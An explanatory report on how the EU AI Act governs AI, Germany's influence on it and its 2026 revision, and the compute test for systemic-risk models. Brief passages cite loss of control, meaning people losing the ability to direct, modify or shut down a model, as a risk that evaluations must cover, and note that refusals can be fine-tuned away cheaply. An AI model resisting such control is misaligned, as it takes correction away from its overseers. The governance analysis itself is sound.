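# Technical AI governance in Germany and the EU: how safety goals become rules and institutions

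## What technical AI governance is and how EU rules on AI are built

Technical AI governance is the use of technical analysis and tools to support effective AI governance. It includes testing what an AI model can do, checking a developer's account of how it trained the model, and translating legal phrases into procedures that engineers can follow. In the European Union, this work mostly supports the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU revised it in July 2026. Many of its duties are stated in general terms. For example, developers of the most capable models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Officials, standards bodies, companies and outside experts then have to decide what that means in practice.

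*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) sets out the field under this name. It uses "technical" for work in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" for the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. It distinguishes the field from AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems themselves safer. For example, training a model to refuse requests for malicious software is safety research, while building a test that a regulator can use to check whether the model refuses is technical AI governance.

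Reuel and colleagues describe three functions of technical AI governance. It can identify where governance is needed. For example, researchers who track progress in video generation can better predict the risk of deepfakes and so make the case for a response. It can help decision-makers assess their options, since the choice between a registration duty and a disclosure duty, for instance, may depend on technical details. It can also improve the options themselves. A robust way to evaluate a model without access to its internal workings would let more third parties audit models and so make safety requirements easier to enforce. Reuel and colleagues use watermarking, the placing of hidden signals in AI-generated content, as an example of policymakers acting before a technical question was settled. Policymakers in several jurisdictions took up the idea while it was still unclear whether existing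 methods could achieve what they wanted.

The same paper sorts the field's open problems into a table. One side lists capacities, the things people who govern AI need to be able to do. The other lists targets, the parts of AI development and use those capacities apply to. The table gives one or two problems for each pairing of capacity and target.

| Capacity | Data | Computing power | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
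|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding problematic training data | Classifying what a data centre is computing | Reliable and efficient evaluations | Measuring effects on users and society |
| Access | Letting outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Providing researchers with computing resources | Giving third parties access to models | Access to user logs |
| Verification | Confirming what data a developer used | Confirming where chips are and what they compute | Confirming a model's properties | Audits that others can check |
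| Security | Preventing extraction of training data | Tamper-resistant hardware | Preventing theft of models | Detecting attacks on a model in use |

Two further capacities, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, apply to all four targets. Ecosystem monitoring means following how AI development and its effects change over time. Assessment, verification and operationalisation matter most for the AI Act.

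Assessment is the ability to evaluate AI systems, both technically and for their wider effects on society. Its most familiar form is model evaluation. The GPAI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) uses "model evaluation" for a range of methods for assessing a model's systemic risks throughout its life. For example, an evaluator might give a model a copy of a program with a known flaw and record whether the model can find and exploit the flaw unaided. Reuel and colleagues called parts of this work more an art than a science. Their open questions include how to measure how thorough an evaluation is and how to account for test questions that the model has already seen in training.

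Verification is the ability to confirm a claim about an AI system. Suppose a developer tells a regulator how much computation it used to train a model. The EU uses this figure to help decide which models fall under its strictest rules. To check it, the regulator would need evidence from the hardware or from the company that runs the data centre, ideally obtained without exposing trade secrets. The regulator would also have to account for evasion, since a cloud customer can split a training run across several accounts or add noise to its pattern of use.

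Operationalisation turns principles and legal requirements into concrete technical procedures or standards. For example, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the AI Act's requirements for systems in sensitive uses down into verification activities. It sorts these by the kind of check involved and the stage of the system's life to which they apply. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) goes further and provides 43 criteria that a computer can check, drawn from Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Its developers tested the tool on only two systems, where it reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour.

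They also describe the tool's limits. Software can check an open-ended legal standard only after someone has chosen explicit numbers for it, and that choice is a small legal and political decision made during an engineering task. Until official standards and enforcement settle what the law means, a "failure" in the tool shows only a gap against their own reading of the law. The tool also detects only the kinds of bias that its eight fairness measures capture.

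Reuel and colleagues also warn more broadly against techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes for complex problems that are often about values. Solving every problem in their catalogue, they write, "will not have *solved* AI governance". Some of the tools conflict with each other. For example, wide access to a model makes it harder to secure. Some can be abused, since hardware that reveals secret training runs could also be used to spy on legitimate users. Other problems are hardly technical, such as how to give the countries that AI affects a voice in international decisions. Technical work can support a political settlement on such questions but cannot replace one.

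### From a safety goal to a legal effect

A safety goal has legal effect only if the law provides four things: a scope that sets whom and what it covers, a duty that sets what they must do, evidence that lets an authority tell whether they did it, and a consequence for those who did not. If any of these is missing, the others are ineffective. For example, an authority cannot enforce even a strict duty without evidence of whether people complied.

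One safety goal is to prevent loss of control over AI. The sample *Safety Security Framework* (2025) from the evaluation organisation METR describes this risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The scope in EU law is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. A systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. It significantly affects the EU market, through either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale through the products built on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the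 most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve.

The duty falls on the provider, the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Article 55 does not list the risks, but signatories to the Code of Practice of July 2025 must always assess four, including loss of control, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes.

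The evidence is largely what providers find in their own evaluations and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to a guide to the law by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

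All four links exist on paper, but evidence is the weakest. Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI models, argues that policymakers have to act without a shared and usable understanding of what loss of control is. Without one, an evaluator can hardly measure how close a model has come to it. A second weakness is that providers do most of the testing themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few are binding, and most let the evaluated party evaluate itself. Only two binding provisions apply to the organisation that built the model, one in South Korea's framework act on AI and the other in Article 55. The EU's duty is therefore unusually strong by international comparison.

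### The layers of EU rules

The AI Act is only the top layer of the rules. Several kinds of more detailed texts sit below it, and they differ in who writes them and in their legal force.

The European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, jointly adopted the Act as a regulation. According to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, without first being written into national law. Germany still had to pass an implementing law because each member state must name its own supervisory authorities and set rules on penalties. That law, the KI-MIG, has been in force since 29 July 2026.

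The Commission writes delegated acts, which are binding and can supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law where Parliament and Council have given it that power. For example, it can use them to update the compute threshold for the most capable models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which revised the AI Act in July 2026, also requires the Commission to use delegated acts to specify, by August 2027, where existing product safety law protects people well enough to take the place of parts of the AI Act. Parliament and Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by three months. If either objects, the act does not take effect.

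Implementing acts are also binding and come from the Commission, usually after a vote in a committee of member-state representatives. They set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its content. The Commission will use them to set the detailed arrangements for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under official supervision.

European Commission guidelines are not binding. They explain how the Commission interprets the law, and the Commission states that the interpretation in its guidelines for general-purpose models will guide its enforcement. A provider may interpret the law differently, but it then knows that its supervisor disagrees, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final ruling.

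Codes of practice are also voluntary, but they have a more mixed group of authors. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting. It may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry, academia and independent experts may support the process. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work on the safety chapter of the 2025 Code. Until a harmonised standard is available, a provider can rely on a code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. A provider that doesn't join a code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". If the drafters had not finished in time, or the AI Office had found the result inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules by implementing act. Until the 2026 revision removed the power, the Commission could also give a code general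 validity throughout the EU.

Harmonised standards are voluntary technical documents that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the EU AI Act's *Article 40* (2024) gives products and models that conform to the standard a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. An authority that suspects a breach then has to rebut that presumption. Following a code creates no such presumption, so the authority can judge each case on its facts. Standards take time to write, and the EU's legislators gave delays to the standards as one reason for amending the Act.

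In these layers, the more detailed a text is, the less legal force it tends to have. Article 55 binds every provider of a systemic-risk model, but it specifies only that model evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Code's signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Neither text defines the state of the art in testing for loss of control. This is left to the people who design and run the tests, and it is the main opening for technical AI governance in EU law.

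### Models, systems and their supervisors

The AI Act also distinguishes between models and systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the working product around it, which takes inputs and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. For example, a large language model is a general-purpose AI model, and a program that uses it to sort job applications is an AI system.

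The rules for AI systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. Nine practices are banned as unacceptable, including social scoring and, from December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Strict requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are those in sensitive areas or regulated products listed in the Act. Examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit applicants, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems are subject mainly to transparency duties, and most other systems to few or none. The 2026 revision postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

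Whether an AI system is "high-risk" depends on its use, so even a very simple program can be high-risk if it helps to decide who gets a loan. "Systemic risk" comes from the capabilities of a model, whatever anyone uses it for.

Under *Article 88* of the EU AI Act, the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this task to the AI Office. The office is part of the Commission, and any legal reference to it is a reference to the Commission. According to *Recital 162*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supervision is centralised to make the best use of expertise at EU level.

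National authorities oversee most AI systems. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes two kinds. Notifying authorities designate the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before those systems reach the market. Market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines once products are on the market. National enforcement was slow to start. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27. Marcelin also reports researchers' concern that giving member states so much responsibility could lead to uneven enforcement.

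The 2026 revision moved part of this work to Brussels. The AI Office alone now supervises the providers of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The same-company rule has exceptions, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. If a start-up builds the CV-sorting program on a model licensed from someone else, a national authority supervises the start-up. If the model's own developer sells an identical program, the AI Office supervises the developer, but the national authority still supervises an unrelated employer who uses it.

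Three bodies advise these supervisors and have no power to fine anyone:

- The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, coordinates national authorities and advises them and the Commission.
- The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the Commission announced in European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and advises chiefly on general-purpose models, systemic risks and methods of evaluation.
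- The Advisory Forum brings in industry, start-ups, civil society and academia to advise on wider questions, including standards.

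## How Germany influenced the AI Act and its 2026 revision

Germany twice tried to loosen the AI Act while its text was under negotiation. In late 2023 it joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT. In 2025 and 2026 it pressed for later deadlines and fewer duties for industry. Both times it had allies and got part of what it wanted.

### How a member state shapes EU law

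The Commission proposes an EU law, and Parliament and the Council each settle their own position before negotiating a shared text. In the Council, officials from the member states work through the proposal, their ambassadors in Brussels resolve most of the remaining disputes, and ministers vote. The government that holds the Council's six-month presidency then negotiates with Parliament in three-way talks, or trilogues, which the Commission also attends. A government can lobby the Commission before it publishes a proposal, bargain over the Council's position, or object during the trilogues, when the presidency needs other governments' backing for any concession.

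The Council adopts laws like the AI Act by qualified majority. At least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. A blocking minority needs at least four states that together have more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have almost half of the EU's population, so they can stop a law with the support of any one other country.

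Germany's ministries have to agree before Germany can take a position. If they don't, Germany abstains, which works like a vote against because only votes in favour count towards the majority. The federal government also has to inform the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, which can comment. In January 2026 the Bundesrat received the European Commission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), the proposal to revise the AI Act. The Bundesrat's committees objected in their *Empfehlungen* (2026) that the proposal weakened companies' duty to teach their staff about AI without giving the task to anyone else.

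### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which most people called "foundation models" in 2023. Parliament added binding duties for these models to its position in June 2023, and the trilogue moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models. In November the Spanish presidency met resistance, chiefly from Germany, France and Italy, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

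In a joint paper, the three governments instead proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions, as reported in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Despite the word "mandatory", large and small providers could choose whether to sign, and the rules would bind only those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Developers would also have to produce model cards, which are documents that describe how a model works, its capabilities and its limits.

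The governments gave two reasons, both of which appear in National Technology News' *France, Germany and Italy agree on foundations for AI regulation*. First, they held that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". On this view, the danger arises when someone uses a model, for example to select job applicants, so the duties should apply to that use. Second, they opposed "un-tested norms" for a technology that was still changing quickly. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law forum, added a commercial reason, attributing the paper to pressure from Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which were both developing their own foundation models.

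Critics answered that a code without outside checks or penalties would be little more than a declaration of ethical principles, as the article on Verfassungsblog put it. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed AI Act "would be regarded as a historic failure". Another objection to regulating only uses was practical. A start-up that builds a CV-sorting program on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it or repair a fault inside it. If the law placed every duty on the start-up, the developer would have no duty to fix such faults, despite being best able to do so. The Berlin think tank KIRA lobbied for developers to carry responsibility, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

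The Commission then offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It has two tiers:

- All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content.
- Providers of systemic-risk models also have the stricter duties of Article 55, such as evaluating the models and limiting the risks.

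These duties apply to providers whether or not they sign a code of practice. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, even for a company with a small turnover, as Lawfare explains.

The three governments therefore lost on the main point, since the duties are statutory and carry fines. Parts of their plan survived in another form. The documentation duty covers some of the same ground as their model cards, and a voluntary code provides most of the detail. There were also no sanctions in the first year after the duties began in August 2025, because enforcement had not started. The public record does not show how much of this the joint paper caused, since a code of conduct was already under discussion and EU laws often phase in enforcement.

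Germany's consent was still uncertain in January 2024, but on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. Parliament approved it in March, and the Council formally adopted the Act in May.

### What Germany asked for in 2025 and 2026

Less than two years later, the AI Act was up for negotiation again. In October 2025, before the Commission had published its plans, Germany sent Brussels a ten-page list of changes it wanted to EU digital law. *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on a draft from the digital ministry. The ministries had negotiated over the list for weeks, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

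The main request was a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, which Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger had first proposed several months earlier. Germany also wanted to:

- delete the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain users of high-risk systems must examine how a system could affect people's rights
- extend the Act's exemption for research to tests in real-world conditions
- give small and medium-sized companies a concession that the Act reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees
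- look beyond computing power when deciding which models carry systemic risk.

The federal government told the Bundesrat on 21 April 2026 that it had argued against double regulation of industries that already had strict product rules, and had wanted companies to prove conformity through the procedures they already used (Bundesregierung, 2026). It had also asked for a shorter list of high-risk uses and for national authorities, not the AI Office, to supervise the AI systems of security agencies. It had regularly asked, in the Omnibus negotiations and AI Board meetings, for revised guidelines to make clear that the Act does not cover simple statistical models such as linear regression.

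The request on industry concerned an annex to the Act that lists EU product laws in two sections. AI in Section A products, such as medical devices and radio equipment, must meet both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and those of the product law. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the AI Act's requirements apply only through the product law. The electrical and digital industry association ZVEI wanted to move everything into Section B, arguing in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) that this would spare industrial robots and other products a costly double check. Chancellor Friedrich Merz took up the cause at the Hannover trade fair on 19 April. He promised "where possible, to exempt industrial AI" from what he called a regulatory straitjacket, according to Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026).

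### From proposal to law

The Commission presented the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Wildberger and the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had already backed a delay at a summit in Berlin that month, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. Le Hénanff said that uncertainties in the Act were slowing Europe's ability to innovate.

Germany found it harder to win support for its position on industrial AI. Four days after Merz's speech, the other governments had not followed him. The member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, which set up a conflict with Parliament, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Germany had Parliament's support on this point but faced opposition from other governments in the Council.

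Talks that began on 28 April failed after twelve hours over the overlap with product law, Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The negotiators announced a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

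### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of technical standards, which were late. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
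| At least one regulatory sandbox operating in each member state, alone or jointly with others | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The bans are the main way the Omnibus made the Act stricter. They apply to a provider if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. A general image generator therefore remains legal if its provider has adequate safeguards, which could include filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to detect abuse.

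The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise. The Act already gave the office a role in supervising AI systems built on a model from the same provider. Its competence over these systems is now exclusive and extends to the company groups, platforms and search engines described earlier. The office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over all these systems, including on-site inspections. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the office to act, and the office must respond within four months. The office may also run its own sandbox for such systems. Before the Omnibus was adopted, Lawfare warned that these tasks would further strain an already understaffed office. The final text requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

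The main concession to industry concerned machinery. The European Union moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices, toys and the other product groups stayed in Section A, though the Commission can limit duties where product law already provides equal protection.

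The law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Compared with Germany's requests, the result is mixed:

| Germany's request | Adopted law |
|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules by one year | Delay of 16 months for listed areas and 12 months for regulated products |
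| Exempt industrial AI where possible | Only machinery moved to Section B |
| Use existing procedures to check products | Largely granted |
| Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment | Kept, but users can refer to or reuse parts of their data protection assessment |
| Shorten the list of high-risk uses | List unchanged |
| Extend the research exemption to real-world tests | Exemption unchanged, but more products eligible for supervised real-world testing |
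| Extend the concession for very small firms | Simplified quality management for small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies |
| Keep security agencies' systems under national supervision | Granted for systems provided by law enforcement and border authorities |
| Change the criteria for systemic risk | Criteria unchanged |

This comparison shows what Germany wanted and what the law contains, but not what Germany caused. France also supported the delay, and the late standards were a separate reason for it. The evidence for German influence is better on machinery. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that Germany "pushed hard" to limit the Act's reach into industry, and the result went further than the member states had been willing to go in April. But Parliament wanted this too, and even support from both Germany and Parliament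 was not always enough. The German government said that Parliament largely shared its position on the fundamental rights impact assessment, yet the assessment remained in the Act.

### Simplification or delayed protection

Companies were about to face detailed requirements without the standards that would help them comply, and many member states had not set up the authorities and testing bodies that the system needs. The Omnibus delayed the requirements because the legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without making the rules work. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) welcomed the extra time as "concrete relief" in *AI Act Omnibus*.

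Some critics of the Act wanted the revision to go further. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because the requirements for high-risk systems remain excessive and the EU has only delayed them. The machinery makers' association VDMA had requested the move to Section B, but during the negotiations it complained in its *Short Position* that lawmakers were attaching complicated new provisions to the move. It recommended keeping the original rules if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification.

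Trade unions and safety specialists objected from the other side. The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) argued in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* that the Commission's proposal would leave legal uncertainty in place indefinitely. The fixed dates in the final law address part of that complaint. KAN (2026), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, supported the proposed changes to conformity checks but wanted strict requirements to remain. It argued that employers should rely on training and protective equipment only where safe design is not enough.

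The delay also weakens protection after the sixteen months end, because systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without ever meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, the exemption would have covered only programs first sold before August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

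In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would explain why. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Omnibus leaves the protection of such workers uncertain until August 2028, and that technical standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The difference between machinery and other regulated products is smaller than this suggests, because AI in those products doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements before August 2028 either. But the Commission must first write the requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, so they would be delayed if the Commission is late, while those for medical devices will start to apply on the date in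 the AI Act.

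## Deciding which models carry systemic risk

The Omnibus left the AI Act's test for systemic risk unchanged, although Germany had asked the EU to look beyond computing power. The test determines which developers must evaluate their models for dangers such as loss of control. In practice, it depends mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. The law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

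The underlying definition in Article 3(65) is much vaguer, since it depends on "high-impact capabilities" that at least match those of the leading models. A developer can't apply it without knowing which capabilities count, how to measure them and how close they must be to those of the leading models. Article 51 therefore adds a presumption based on a calculation, and Article 52 sets out a procedure for correcting the presumption when it misclassifies a model.

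The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the category:

- The model has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP.
- The Commission designates the model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

In principle, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can have high-impact capabilities. Article 51 calls for evaluating these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". But until the Commission specifies those tools in a delegated act, compute is the only part of the test that a developer can check by calculation.

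### Calculating training compute

Developers can estimate training compute (C) from the number of parameters (N), which are the model's adjustable values, and the number of tokens (D), which are the words or parts of words in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, so C ≈ 6ND.

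| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it overstates the compute if N is the total number of parameters.

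The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept an estimate based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation. On those assumptions, the larger model in the table would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 53 days on 16,000 chips.

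Providers may choose their method, but they should expect their estimate to be accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin makes no difference to either model in the table. It would matter for a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, whose true figure could be just over the threshold.

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the first training run is only part of the total. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count, because they improve the model only through what people learn from them, if at all.

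### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The duty can arise before training ends, because providers reserve computing capacity in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring their compute use throughout development. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it calculated the figure.

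A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to support this with the model's benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission also advises providers to describe features such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

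The Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore probably find it easier to make its case than the provider of the larger model in the table. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a model that would have been among the most advanced in 2023 might not qualify today.

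Safeguards do not qualify a model for an exemption. If a model could help someone plan a cyberattack but refuses such requests, the Commission still treats it as carrying systemic risk. The provider can later count the refusals as part of the risk mitigation that the law requires.

The provider must meet its systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond.

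### Designation by the Commission

Compute can miss a dangerous model, so the Commission can also designate models individually, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. *Recital 111* presents this power as a complement to the threshold. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. The first three, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the amount of training compute. The others are:

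- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

The annex sets no weights for these criteria, so the Commission has considerable discretion. A provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after at least six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later.

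The Commission depends on this power because the notification system doesn't cover capable models below the threshold. Under the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only when it passes 10^25 FLOP or makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a provider achieves leading capabilities with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission has to find out for itself or rely on the panel. If a provider passes the threshold and fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

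### General-purpose models and modified models

Only a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk in the legal sense. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is a hundred times lower than the one for systemic risk, and it has less legal force because it appears only in guidelines.

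The Commission based its threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models on a recital to the AI Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters as general. It estimated the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission considered 10^23 typical. It allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

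The guidelines also cover who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. They treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or the compute needed to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A company that exceeds this amount becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and must itself notify the Commission and manage the risks. A company that adapts the same model to legal work with 10 billion tokens uses 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1 per cent of the original compute, so it does not become a provider.

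If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In this example, the modifier would reach that limit after training on only 1.4 trillion tokens, so it benefits from knowing the original figure.

The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the one-third criterion and described it as mainly forward-looking. The criterion is also a rough measure of risk, because someone could remove a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks using far less compute, without becoming a provider under this criterion. Under the guidelines, however, the one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

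Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not always exempt it from the rules. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Publishing a model as open source does not exempt it from the systemic-risk rules, though it can exempt less advanced models from some documentation duties.

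### Why the law uses compute

Compute has a practical advantage over most measures of risk because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. An evaluator can test whether a model can write malicious software only after at least some training, when the developer has already spent much of the money and may be close to release. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's recitals, providers are expected to know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold, because training takes so much planning.

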